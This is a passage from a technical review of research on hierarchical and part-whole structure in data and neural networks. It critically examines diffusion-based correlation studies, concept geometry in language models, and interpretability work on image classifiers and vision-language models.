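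For photographs, they divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and represented each patch with a vector from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They measured how far each patch's vector moved instead of recording whether the patch had changed. Across 344 photographs, with 128 runs for each, the susceptibility peaked between 0.6T and 0.7T. In a separate measurement using ConvNeXt, class similarity dropped sharply at about 0.6T, so the peak and the class transition roughly coincide.

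The text result has no such cross-check because the passages have no class labels, so Sclocchi and colleagues infer a transition from the peak alone. The maximum correlation length of 7–8 tokens is also far from the infinite length in the idealised model, although real sentences have limited depth. This length fits blocks the size of a phrase or short clause, but the measurement does not show whether the blocks follow grammatical boundaries, which Sclocchi and colleagues leave to future work.

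### Which results require a hierarchy

Both studies include a null baseline without a hierarchy. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart used a Gaussian mixture of two round clouds of points in 1,024 dimensions. Each cloud is a class, but its points have no parts. Sclocchi and colleagues used a Gaussian random field, a random pattern with neither classes nor parts, in which nearby positions have similar values and the similarity falls slowly with distance.

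| Result | Random Hierarchy Model | Gaussian mixture | Gaussian random field | Photographs | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp loss of the class | yes | yes | no classes | yes | no class labels |
| Early layers more similar than class scores after the loss | yes | no | no result | yes | no result |
| Block size peaks before full noise | yes | no result | no | yes | yes |

Two clouds of points also produce the sharp change of class, so that change is not evidence of hierarchy. The reversal of the layers is better evidence, but the comparison changed the classifier as well as the data. The classifier for the mixture was a fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives the whole input, while units in ConvNeXt's early layers receive only small regions. This difference could partly explain why the mixture showed no reversal.

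In the Gaussian random field, noise destroys fine detail first and broad patterns later. The blocks of change therefore grow steadily until t = T, without an earlier peak. So the resemblance between nearby patches or words is not enough to explain the peaks in photographs and text.

A flat set of many classes is harder to rule out. Suppose images fell into a thousand separate clusters with no parts. Near the noise level where the cluster changes, some runs would stay in the original cluster and change little, while others would switch and change everywhere, so changes in distant patches would be correlated. With more noise, almost every run would switch, and the correlation would fall again. Such data should also produce a peak in correlation, but neither study tests for one in this kind of mixture.

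The two explanations differ in how the peak builds up. In a hierarchy, the blocks grow gradually as the noise approaches the transition, whereas a switch between clusters affects the whole image at once. The photographs show regions of change that grow with the noise, but a 7 × 7 grid is too coarse to measure their growth well. CLIP also mixes information between patches, so a change in one part of the image can alter the vectors for the rest. The text result is less open to this objection, because its correlations extend over only 7–8 tokens of a 128-token passage. A closer null baseline for text would be to mask and refill a sequence in which each word depends only on the few before it.

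The denoiser could also contribute to the results. The theory assumes a perfect denoiser that knows the rules of the source, but the experiments on photographs used a trained network called a U-Net. A U-Net combines small regions into larger ones and then works back down to the pixels. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart point out that this resembles the upward and downward passes of belief propagation. A network of this shape might favour images built from reusable parts even where the data contain little such structure. The null baselines do not test this, because both used an exact formula to remove the noise. Training a U-Net on data without a hierarchy and repeating the measurements would test this directly.

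This problem should shrink as denoisers improve, since a denoiser that reproduces the data distribution exactly adds no bias. The peaks also appeared with two kinds of noise and two kinds of data, so a quirk of one network is a less likely explanation. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) presents the image and text results together as support for compositional structure in natural data. They do support it, but mainly through the reversal and the peaks, and neither yet has a baseline that closely matches the real experiment.

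### Long-range correlations in text

An older argument for hierarchy in text doesn't use a denoiser. In *Critical Behavior in Physics and Probabilistic Formal Languages* (2017), Henry Lin and Max Tegmark studied how the mutual information between two symbols in a text changes with the distance between them. Mutual information measures how much knowing one symbol helps predict the other, and it is zero if they are independent. In a Markov chain, where each symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones, it generally falls exponentially with distance. Lin and Tegmark showed that it can fall much more slowly, as a power of the distance, in a source with tree-shaped rules, and they found roughly this kind of decay in natural text.

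Distances within a tree explain the difference. In a tree with branching factor s, two symbols r positions apart typically have their nearest common ancestor about logₛ r levels up. If each link preserves a fraction λ of the correlation, the path up to the ancestor and down again preserves about

$$\lambda^{2\log_s r}=r^{-2\log(1/\lambda)/\log s}$$

which is a power of r. The difference is large at long range. If the dependence halves each time the distance doubles, it is ten times weaker at 100 tokens than at 10. If it halves every ten tokens, as in a Markov chain, it is about 500 times weaker.

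Slow decay of correlations is evidence against simple Markov models of text, but not specifically for trees. The Gaussian random field has no hierarchy, yet its correlations decay as a power of distance. Repetition and topic can also link distant words. Mézard gives an example from his own article in which the next word to predict is "loss". The most useful clues are much earlier passages that define the loss, which need not be in the same phrase or sentence.

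### Hierarchical n-gram models

Another approach is to build a tree into a language model and measure how well the model predicts text. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. The classical version counts how often each sequence occurs. This fails for long sequences because most of them never occur twice. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the counts with a trained network called a tree-gram.

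A tree-gram starts with one vector per position. At each layer it combines some neighbouring pairs by multiplying their vectors element by element and applying a matrix, and it passes the others up on their own. This roughly halves the number of vectors, so a model with context length n = 32 goes from 32 vectors to 17, 9, 5, 3 and 2. A downward pass then carries the result back to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. The designer sets n and the vector size d separately, but the network learns what the hidden vectors represent.

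In their main experiments, Das and colleagues trained tree-grams on 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories. They estimated the lowest possible prediction error for each context length from the level on which several large language models converged. They then compared the tree-grams' error with this estimate. Tree-grams matched it up to about n = 8 and did far better than classical n-gram models. They also beat shallow transformers of the same size up to about that length. Deep transformers did better than tree-grams with longer contexts.

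The good match at short range shows that combining neighbours in a tree is enough to capture most of what the last seven tokens reveal about the next one in these stories. The gap at longer range may mean that a fixed tree misses long-range dependencies, but Das and colleagues note that it could also result from imperfect training. The tree does not account for all of the performance, because the model also contains standard transformer components. Removing one of these, a small network at each layer, while matching the parameter count increased the prediction error from 1.85 to 1.97 nats in one tree and from 1.81 to 1.94 in another.

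Comparing trees reveals more about structure. Das and colleagues trained seven versions that combined neighbours at different positions, towards the start, middle or end of the context. All seven reached nearly the same overall error, with small differences at the last few positions. If English had one correct tree and the model needed it, the wrong trees should have done noticeably worse. Each version also applies the same tree to every passage, regardless of where phrases begin and end, so none of the trees can be a parse of the sentences.

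In a further experiment, the model could use any of 36,720 trees for each passage. It came to rely heavily on a few, and removing close to 95% of the possible combinations barely changed its predictions. But the trees it relied on depended on the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting conditions for training, so Das and colleagues draw no linguistic conclusions from them. The forward-backward tests have the same limitation, since they can show that photographs or text behave like data from a tree, but not which parts belong to which wholes.

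## Is-a relations measured in trained models

Language models ordinarily learn by continuing text, without being given a taxonomy. To test whether their representations contain one anyway, researchers compare the vectors for concepts at different levels, such as animal, bird and owl. The most detailed theory predicts right angles between some of these vectors. Critics reply that right angles arise easily in a space with thousands of dimensions.

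### From word lists to concept vectors

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where it assigns a probability to each possible next token. By then the model has computed a vector λ(x) for the text so far. It also stores a vector γ(y), called an unembedding vector, for every token y in its vocabulary. Their dot product determines the probability:

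$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}$$

These probabilities do not fix the angles between unembedding vectors. Stretching all the γ(y) in one direction and shrinking λ(x) to match changes the angles but leaves every output the same. Park and colleagues settle the matter by whitening, which shifts and rescales the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in every direction across the vocabulary:

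$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y)-\mathrm{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

They chose whitening because their earlier theory required a space in which contrasts that can be freely combined, such as male–female and French–English, are at right angles.

In this framework, a concept is a set of words. "Animal" is the set of all words for animals, and "bird" is its child because every word for a bird is in that set. Adding the vector for "animal" to the model's final representation should make animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to each other. If adding the vector also raised the odds of "dog" relative to "owl", the vector would partly represent "dog".

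Adding a vector **ℓ** changes the log-odds of word y₁ over word y₀ by **ℓ**·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). For two animal words this change has to be zero, so all animal words have the same dot product with **ℓ**. All other words share a lower value by the same reasoning. If we place the origin so that the lower value is 0, the higher value gives the vector a natural length. Concepts then have lengths as well as directions, and we can subtract one from another.

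The vectors for a choice among several categories form the corners of a polytope. Mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, and adding a fourth category makes a tetrahedron. Mammal, bird and fish could not all lie on one line, because any movement along the line that made fish more likely would also change the odds of mammal against bird.

The prediction about parents and children follows from the same requirement. The step from animal to bird, **ℓ**(bird) − **ℓ**(animal), changes the odds of birds against other animals. Adding the animal vector should leave those odds alone, so the two should be at right angles:

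$$\boldsymbol\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\boldsymbol\ell_{\text{bird}}-\boldsymbol\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

Suppose animal is (2, 0, 0), bird is (2, 2, 0) and mammal is (2, 0, 2). The step from animal to bird is (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. Bird and mammal have a cosine similarity of 4/8 = 0.5 because they share the animal component. The theory therefore predicts that siblings are similar and that the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent.

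### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They used 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. Each synset's word set included the words of all its descendants, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. Where a synset had several parents, they used only one, so the test could not detect the cross-classification that people use for foods.

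They estimated each concept vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction that separates groups:

$$\boldsymbol\ell_w=(\mathbf u_w\cdot\bar{\mathbf g}_w)\,\mathbf u_w,\qquad \mathbf u_w=\frac{C_w^{\dagger}\,\bar{\mathbf g}_w}{\|C_w^{\dagger}\,\bar{\mathbf g}_w\|}$$

Here **ḡ**_w is the average whitened vector of the concept's words, C_w is their covariance matrix and † denotes a pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse gives less weight to directions in which the words differ, so the concept's words have similar dot products with the resulting vector. A plain average also points in roughly the right direction, but the dot products then vary more around the expected value.

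To check that such vectors exist, the researchers fitted each one on 70% of a concept's words and projected the rest onto it. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words' scores dropped to near 0. The animal vector therefore captures something that animal words share, including those it was not fitted on.

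Cosine similarities between concepts also followed distances in WordNet, with siblings such as mammal and bird close together. After shuffling, siblings became nearly orthogonal. The cosine between a parent and the step to its child was near 0 throughout the noun hierarchy. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in the larger model LLaMA-3-8B.

Park and colleagues also added the difference between two concepts to the model's final representation, and measured the effect on pairs of words at the same level and one level down:

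| Difference added | Change in log-odds | Pair one level down | Change in log-odds |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The change in log-odds depends only on the dot products of the added vector with two unembedding vectors, so it is the same for every text and involves none of the model's earlier layers. The researchers also fitted the added vectors on all the words, including those in the test, with a method designed to give the words of a concept equal dot products. This method should produce a small average effect on mammals against reptiles. The effect still varied between individual pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.22 in log-odds, or a factor of about 3.4 in the odds.

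### What meaningless concepts produce

Critics ran the same code on word sets that have no sensible hierarchy, including words for emotions and five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated objects each. The plots showed the same right angles and polytopes. Words for joy and sadness were also orthogonal, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Even a random, untrained unembedding matrix gave this geometry for animals.

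Three random vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on a line, so they form a polytope (a triangle) whatever their labels are. A triangle for mammal, bird and fish is therefore no evidence that the model groups them under "animal".

Right angles need more care. The cosine between two random unit vectors in n dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. For n = 2,048 this is about 0.022, so two unrelated concepts will look orthogonal. But the parent appears on both sides of the main prediction. If **p** and **c** are unrelated vectors of equal length L, so that **p**·**c** ≈ 0, then

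$$\cos(\mathbf p,\mathbf c-\mathbf p)=\frac{\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf c-L^2}{L\cdot\sqrt2\,L}\approx-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx-0.71$$

High dimensionality therefore explains why Park and colleagues found cosines far from 0 when they replaced each parent with a random concept, but it does not by itself explain a cosine of 0 between a parent and the step to its child.

The dot product of a parent's vector and the step from parent to child can be 0 just because the child's words also belong to the parent. Suppose an arbitrary parent "concept" contains only the words "dog" and "sandwich", with the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the child contains only "dog". If each concept's vector is the average of its word vectors, the parent is (0.5, 0.5), the child is (1, 0) and the step between them is (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of parent and step is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Park and colleagues prove in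 an appendix that the parent and step are at a right angle for any set of words and any subset of it, if the word vectors are mutually orthogonal and equally long.

The theory makes four predictions of this kind, and none of them requires meaningful concepts if the word sets are nested:

| Vectors predicted to be orthogonal | Cosine for unrelated vectors of equal length | Cosine for nested sets of unrelated words |
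|---|---:|---:|
| Parent; step to its child | −0.71 | 0 |
| Parent; difference between two of its children | about 0 | 0 |
| Difference between two parents; difference between two children of one of them | about 0 | 0 |
| Step from grandparent to parent; step from parent to child | −0.50 | 0 |

Park and colleagues anticipated the problem of shared words. With complete word sets, the cosine between parent and step was near 0 even for shuffled vectors. They then took a separate random 70% of each concept's words, so the parent's set no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for the real ones.

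The value of −0.2 is roughly what we would expect from overlap. Take a parent with 200 unrelated words and a child with 50 of them. After sampling, the parent has 140 words and the child has 35, of which about 24.5 are also in the parent's sample. With unit-length word vectors, **p**·**c** is 24.5/(140 × 35) = 0.0050, and **p**·**p** is 1/140 = 0.0071. The dot product of parent and step, **p**·**c** − **p**·**p**, is now negative, and the cosine is −0.16.

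The 70% control therefore shows that the result does not come only from overlapping word lists. Words for animals share a component in the trained model, so two different samples of them give nearly the same animal vector, but shuffling destroys that component.

A nearly right angle between the parent direction and the step from parent to child does not show that the model divides animals into birds and mammals. An arbitrary child category, such as animals whose names begin with "c", would also produce one. Its words would share the animal component, so its average would lie about as far along the animal direction as the average for all animals, and the step would be nearly perpendicular to the parent. A comparison with arbitrary subsets of real categories would show whether the right angles depend on the subcategory making sense.

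The similarity between siblings, such as mammal and bird, is the better evidence for a taxonomy. Mammal and bird share almost no words, so overlap cannot make their vectors similar, and unrelated vectors would have a cosine near 0. The heatmaps show only that nearby concepts in WordNet tend to have similar vectors. Park and colleagues did not compare how well a tree fits with how well a ring, a grid or overlapping clusters fit, as Kemp and Tenenbaum did for data on animals.

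The right angles also depend on whitening. When the vectors were centred but not whitened, the cosines between parents and steps were no longer close to 0. Whitening doesn't change the model's outputs, so we can't use the outputs to decide which set of angles is correct. The similarity between related concepts may be the more basic finding. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to how often words appear near one another, without requiring exact right angles.

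### Linear maps from child to parent

The method of Park and colleagues applies only to the final layer and to concepts that single tokens can express. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked at the layers in between and at names such as "Babe Ruth" that take several tokens. They asked whether a simple function could turn the representation of a child into that of its parent:

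$$R(\mathbf s)=W\mathbf s+\mathbf b$$

Here **s** is the child's representation at one layer, and the output approximates the parent's representation at a later layer. The matrix W describes how the later representation responds to small changes in the earlier one, averaged over eight training examples. Sakata and colleagues fitted a separate W for each level of each taxonomy. They then inverted the function to get a concept direction for each parent, such as "is a baseball player", and assigned each child to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's representation.

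The researchers tested four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen3 families on five subjects. Places form a part-whole hierarchy (Osaka, Japan, Asia), while the researchers treated people, organisations, organisms and research topics as is-a hierarchies. They took the training and test examples from different top-level branches. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

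To see whether the model uses these directions, they edited the child's representation at every layer, subtracting the direction of its true parent and adding that of another. An edit succeeded if the new parent became more probable than the old one. This worked for changing Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player, but not for changing LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels, were better than those of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, even though the classifier had seen some of the test data:

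| Subject | Correct parent: linear map | Correct parent: classifier | Successful edits: linear map | Successful edits: classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Places | 68% | 55% | 67% | 58% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| People | 89% | 63% | 65% | 32% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 57% | 35% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 57% | 28% |

Sakata and colleagues kept only the relations that the model had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. For Llama 3.1 8B, this removed more than half of the most specific research topics. These percentages therefore measure how much of the known information a linear map can find and alter, not how much taxonomy the model knows.

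A map can be good at identifying parents but poor at editing answers. On the relations that all four models got right, the map for Qwen3 14B identified the right parent for 80% of organisms, but only 12% of the edits worked. Maps also transferred between subjects better when used to identify parents than when used to edit answers.

The edits show that a parent's direction can affect the answer, which goes further than the output-layer arithmetic of Park and colleagues. But they do not show that the levels are linked, because the researchers scored each edit only on the relation they had changed. We do not know whether turning a baseball player into a physicist also makes the model call him a scientist rather than an athlete. A model with a separate flat list of categories for each level could pass the same test.

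Some of the decoded chains are also inconsistent. For "dolphin", the maps correctly gave Cetacea, the order of whales and dolphins, but then gave fish instead of mammal. For Leping, a city in China, they gave India as the country but Eastern Asia as the region. This can happen because the method uses a separate map for each level and doesn't require their answers to agree.

Sakata and colleagues report that accuracy and editing success peaked when they limited the maps to about 150–250 of the full representations' 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. The dimensions differed between subjects, but the arrangement of the concept vectors within them seemed similar. They compared these arrangements using persistent homology, which tracks how clusters merge and loops form as points are linked at increasing distances. The average difference between two taxonomies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a taxonomy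 and nouns from ordinary text such as film reviews.

That comparison changes both the source of the points and how they are processed. The points for the taxonomies are concept vectors that have passed through a fitted linear map and an average, while the points for ordinary text are raw representations of single nouns. Some of the gap could come from this processing. Shuffling the parents before fitting the maps would give a closer null baseline.

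### Image classifiers and a genome model

Older evidence for class hierarchy in image classifiers first came from their mistakes. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Bilal and colleagues examined networks trained on ImageNet's thousand categories. They arranged the categories by a hierarchy and found that most errors fell within groups, so a network would confuse one dog breed with another far more often than with a vehicle. Early layers could separate broad groups after a few passes through the training data, while later layers took much longer to separate individual categories. The researchers then redesigned a network to take account of the groups, which improved its accuracy.

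Visual resemblance may be enough to explain these errors, since two dog breeds look alike and a classifier with no concept of "dog" would still confuse them. Grouped errors also do not guarantee grouped representations, and Peterson and colleagues found no clear hierarchy in their narrow-label classifier. The 2017 networks are obsolete as image classifiers, but the question of whether a taxonomy adds anything beyond similarity also applies to the language models above.

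The evolutionary tree of species is a taxonomy that does not depend on lexicographers. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire looked for this tree in the representations of Evo 2, a model that predicts the next base in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. The researchers averaged the representations over stretches of each bacterial genome to get one point per species. The points lay on a curved surface, and distances along it closely tracked evolutionary distances between the species.

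The evolutionary distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them through their common ancestor in the evolutionary tree. People choose the names and ranks of the groups, but not the order in which the lineages split. A match between a model's representations and this tree is therefore better evidence that the representations reflect structure in the world than a match with WordNet, whose editors chose the links.

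The result is weaker evidence of how the model arrived at the structure. Related bacteria have similar DNA, so even counts of short DNA sequences carry information about ancestry. To show that the model had learned more than this, its distances would have to follow the tree more closely than those counts do. Bacteria also pass genes directly to unrelated species, so no single tree describes the history of every gene.

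### Consistency of answers across levels

*Vision LLMs Are Bad at Hierarchical Visual Understanding, and LLMs Are the Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) tests a model's taxonomy by asking about the same photograph at several levels, which requires no assumption about vectors. It uses about a million four-choice questions, built from six taxonomies and four image collections, to test models that take both images and text. A model could identify an anemone fish, for example, but fail to identify the same animal as a vertebrate.

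A model counts as consistent only if it is right at every level, from the most general group to the most specific. A model that is right 95% of the time at each of six levels would get only 0.95⁶ = 74% of the complete chains right if its errors were independent. A low score on complete chains can therefore come from ordinary errors at each level. A correct specific answer with a wrong general one is a clearer sign of a missing is-a link.

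Tan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the language model inside these systems, because many open language models also made mistakes about the taxonomies when given only text. Fine-tuning a system on the researchers' image questions improved the consistency of its language model more than the system's consistency on images. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current systems.

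Inconsistent answers do not rule out the geometry that Park and colleagues measured. Vectors for anemone fish and vertebrate may share a component that the model fails to use when it answers a question. People's is-a judgements can also be intransitive, as Hampton found with car seats and furniture, but those categories have loose boundaries. An anemone fish is a vertebrate by definition, so a model that calls something an anemone fish but denies that it is a vertebrate has made a mistake.

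## Parts and wholes measured in trained models

Every owl is a bird, but which wing belongs to which owl depends on the photograph, so tests of part-whole structure look at how a network represents individual images and sentences. Suppose a photograph shows a cat beside a dog. If researchers can decode "ear", "cat" and "dog" from the network's representation, it contains information about both parts and wholes, but this does not show that it represents which animal the ear belongs to.

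A network can also link a type of part to a type of whole without linking the individual instances. It might treat wheels as evidence for cars, and so detect both in a photograph of a street, without representing which wheel belongs to which car.

### Part and object units in image classifiers

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether single units of image classifiers respond to parts and objects. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply each unit's filter at every position in the image, so that each unit produces a map of activations. For reference labels they combined several image collections into one, called Broden, with 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part. Most of the labels cover exact regions of pixels. The method has three steps:

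1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the region M above the threshold.
3. Compare M with the region L that carries a given label, such as "leg", by dividing their overlap by their combined area:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|}$$

The sums run over all images. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if this score exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold. For example, if the unit marks 100 pixels, the label covers 100 pixels and the two overlap in 10, the score is 10/190 ≈ 0.05. The unit then counts as a detector even though 90% of the region it marks lies outside the label.

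For AlexNet, a 2012 network design, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also give counts that rely on people instead of this score. One group of people described what each unit responds to, and another group checked the descriptions. In a copy of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, the confirmed descriptions fell into these types:

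| Description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour or texture | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| All units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

If a network first found parts and then assembled them into objects, we would expect part units to appear in earlier layers than object units. AlexNet does not fit this pattern, since its second layer has 22 object units and no part units. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports results that fit slightly better for VGG-16, a deeper network from 2014. Two layers before the last convolutional layer, VGG-16 had units for 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. In the last convolutional layer, it had units for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. The difference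 in parts is small, and even a clear order would not show that the object units depend on the part units.

A network's training task also affects how many parts it represents. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) reports that parts emerged much less in a network trained to recognise scenes than in one trained to detect objects.

As a baseline, Bau, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which keeps all the information but changes what each unit responds to. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so arbitrary directions match human concepts much less often than the network's own units do. A count of detectors can also miss information, because a network that undoes the rotation would classify images exactly as before.

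Broden's labels can't be used to test whether a network links a part to the particular object it belongs to, because Broden merges part names across objects. A pixel on a cat's leg has the separate labels "cat" and "leg", and a pixel on a dog's leg has the same "leg" label. A unit that fires on all legs scores well whether or not the network represents which animal each leg belongs to.

Removing units gives better evidence for general links between parts and wholes. In VGG-16, the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When these units were set to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5% but barely changed accuracy over all 365 scene types. The classifier therefore uses things in a scene to recognise it.

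Bau and colleagues found a similar dependence in a network that generates pictures of churches. Activating 20 door units added a door where a building had a window, but not on a tree or in the sky. Later layers must have used information about the surroundings, which is consistent with a general link between doors and buildings.

### The car circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence of a link between parts and wholes in the weights between units of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One unit in the network's middle layers detects cars, and its main inputs from the previous layer are detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from each input form a small grid, with one weight for each position in the area that the car unit covers. At each position, an input excites the car unit if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight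 is negative. Windows excite the unit at the top of its area and wheels at the bottom.

A correlation between car, window and wheel units would not show this arrangement. Suppose the car unit covers only two positions, top and bottom. Its weights for windows are +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and its weights for wheels are the reverse. An upright car gives 1 + 1 = 2, while an upside-down car gives −2, which the network sets to zero. A unit with weights of +1 everywhere would give 2 in both cases. Almost all cars in photographs are upright, so both units would correlate equally well with cars, windows and wheels, even though only the first unit's output depends on where the parts are.

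The network also represents how a dog's parts are arranged. Over several layers, separate units respond to left-facing and right-facing heads and inhibit each other, before a later unit responds to both. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could instead have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

Arrangement also matters for object recognition more generally. In *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020) rearranged the pixels of small photographs in a fixed way, in both training and testing. This made convolutional networks worse at recognising objects, but had much less effect on how well they judged textures or average colour. Unlike the car circuit, this experiment does not identify any parts.

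The weights of the car circuit link wheels and windows to cars in general. They also roughly link particular wheels to a particular car, because the car unit's activation at a given position depends on nearby wheels. This would distinguish two cars at opposite ends of a street, but not necessarily two that overlap.

In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs and has no dedicated car unit, so the link is harder to follow. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units, since cars and dogs seldom appear together. A count of single-unit detectors could therefore miss cars even though the network still represents them.

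The car circuit is one example from an old network, which Olah and colleagues chose because it was understandable. Their strongest check was to set all of a detector's weights by hand and see whether it behaved like the original, which they did for curves but not for cars.

### Object parts in vision-language models

Many newer systems join an image encoder to a language model, which receives a vector for each small patch of the image. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested whether parts such as ears and tails can be decoded from these vectors. They used four systems from the LLaVA family, all with the same image encoder, CLIP, and with language models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. The test images were 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animal, with 2,840 labelled part regions.

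The readout is the logit lens, which applies the language model's final output step to the vector at an earlier layer. This gives every token in the vocabulary a probability for each patch. Takishita and colleagues then look up the rank of the correct word, such as "ear", and convert it to a score:

$$r=1-\frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log|V|}$$

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, first place scores 1, third place 0.89 and eighth place 0.80. Each region gets the score of its best patch, which raises the score expected by chance. Random ranks would average about 0.10 for one patch, but about 0.43 for the best of 50 independent patches.

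The measured scores are well above that. Takishita and colleagues also scored the name of the whole animal from the same part regions:

| Subject | LLaVA 13B: part | LLaVA 13B: whole | TinyLLaVA: part | TinyLLaVA: whole |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bird | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Cat | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Dog | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Horse | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Person | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

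A system can do better on a whole than on its parts, or the reverse. TinyLLaVA, the smallest system, does better on dogs than on their parts, whereas all the systems do better on the parts of people than on "person". The low score for "person" may be partly due to competition from words such as "man" and "woman".

Part scores rise at different depths in different systems. In LLaVA 13B, they jump at about 20% and 40% of the way through the language model's layers, then nearly level off. In LLaVA 7B, they climb steeply until about 60% of the way through.

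To find out where the information comes from, Takishita and colleagues blocked attention, the mechanism through which each patch draws on other patches. They cut the part region off from the rest of the image in the image encoder, in the language model or in both:

- Blocking attention in the language model lowered the scores only slightly, so the vectors from CLIP already contain most of the information.
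- Blocking it in both components lowered them sharply. Some parts remained identifiable on their own, such as a person's leg.
- Blocking it only in the image encoder lowered them much less, because the language model made up for most of the loss.

LLaVA 13B recovered fully when Takishita and colleagues blocked the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, but not when they blocked the last 12. Blocking the last 18 was almost as harmful as blocking all 24. These results suggest that layers 7 to 18 do something that the language model cannot replace. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers do this, but leaving only those six intact made almost no difference.

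Identifying a part therefore depends on its surroundings, but this doesn't show that it depends on the whole object in particular, because blocking attention cuts an ear off from the sofa as well as from the rest of the cat. Each photograph also contains only one animal of the labelled kind, and the score doesn't compare that animal with others in the picture. A more direct test would use a photograph of a cat beside a dog to check whether patches on the cat's ear score higher for "cat" than for "dog", and whether blocking attention to the cat's body removes the difference.

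The same study shows how much a result can depend on the readout. When Takishita and colleagues used CLIP's own text encoder to identify parts, it did far worse than the LLaVA systems. Those systems get their visual information from CLIP, so the text encoder's poor result does not show that CLIP's visual representation lacks information about parts.

### SynDaCaTE

Photographs do not come with a complete list of their parts, so *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) uses simple generated images in which lines make up characters and characters make up words. Every object has a class and a pose, which is the set of numbers needed to draw it. A line's pose has six numbers, for the coordinates of its ends, its thickness and its brightness. A character's pose has eight, including its position, size and rotation. Inferring the hierarchy takes two steps, first from the image to the parts and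 then from the parts to the wholes.

To see which step is harder, Levi and van der Wilk compared an ordinary convolutional network with a capsule network, a 2017 design intended to infer wholes from their parts. Both learned to classify single characters on training sets of 100 to 60,000 examples. With few examples, the capsule network was much less accurate. The researchers then trained a separate network to output the lines in an image, and gave both classifiers its last hidden layer instead of the image. Both improved and the gap between them nearly vanished, so the hard step for the capsule network is finding the parts.

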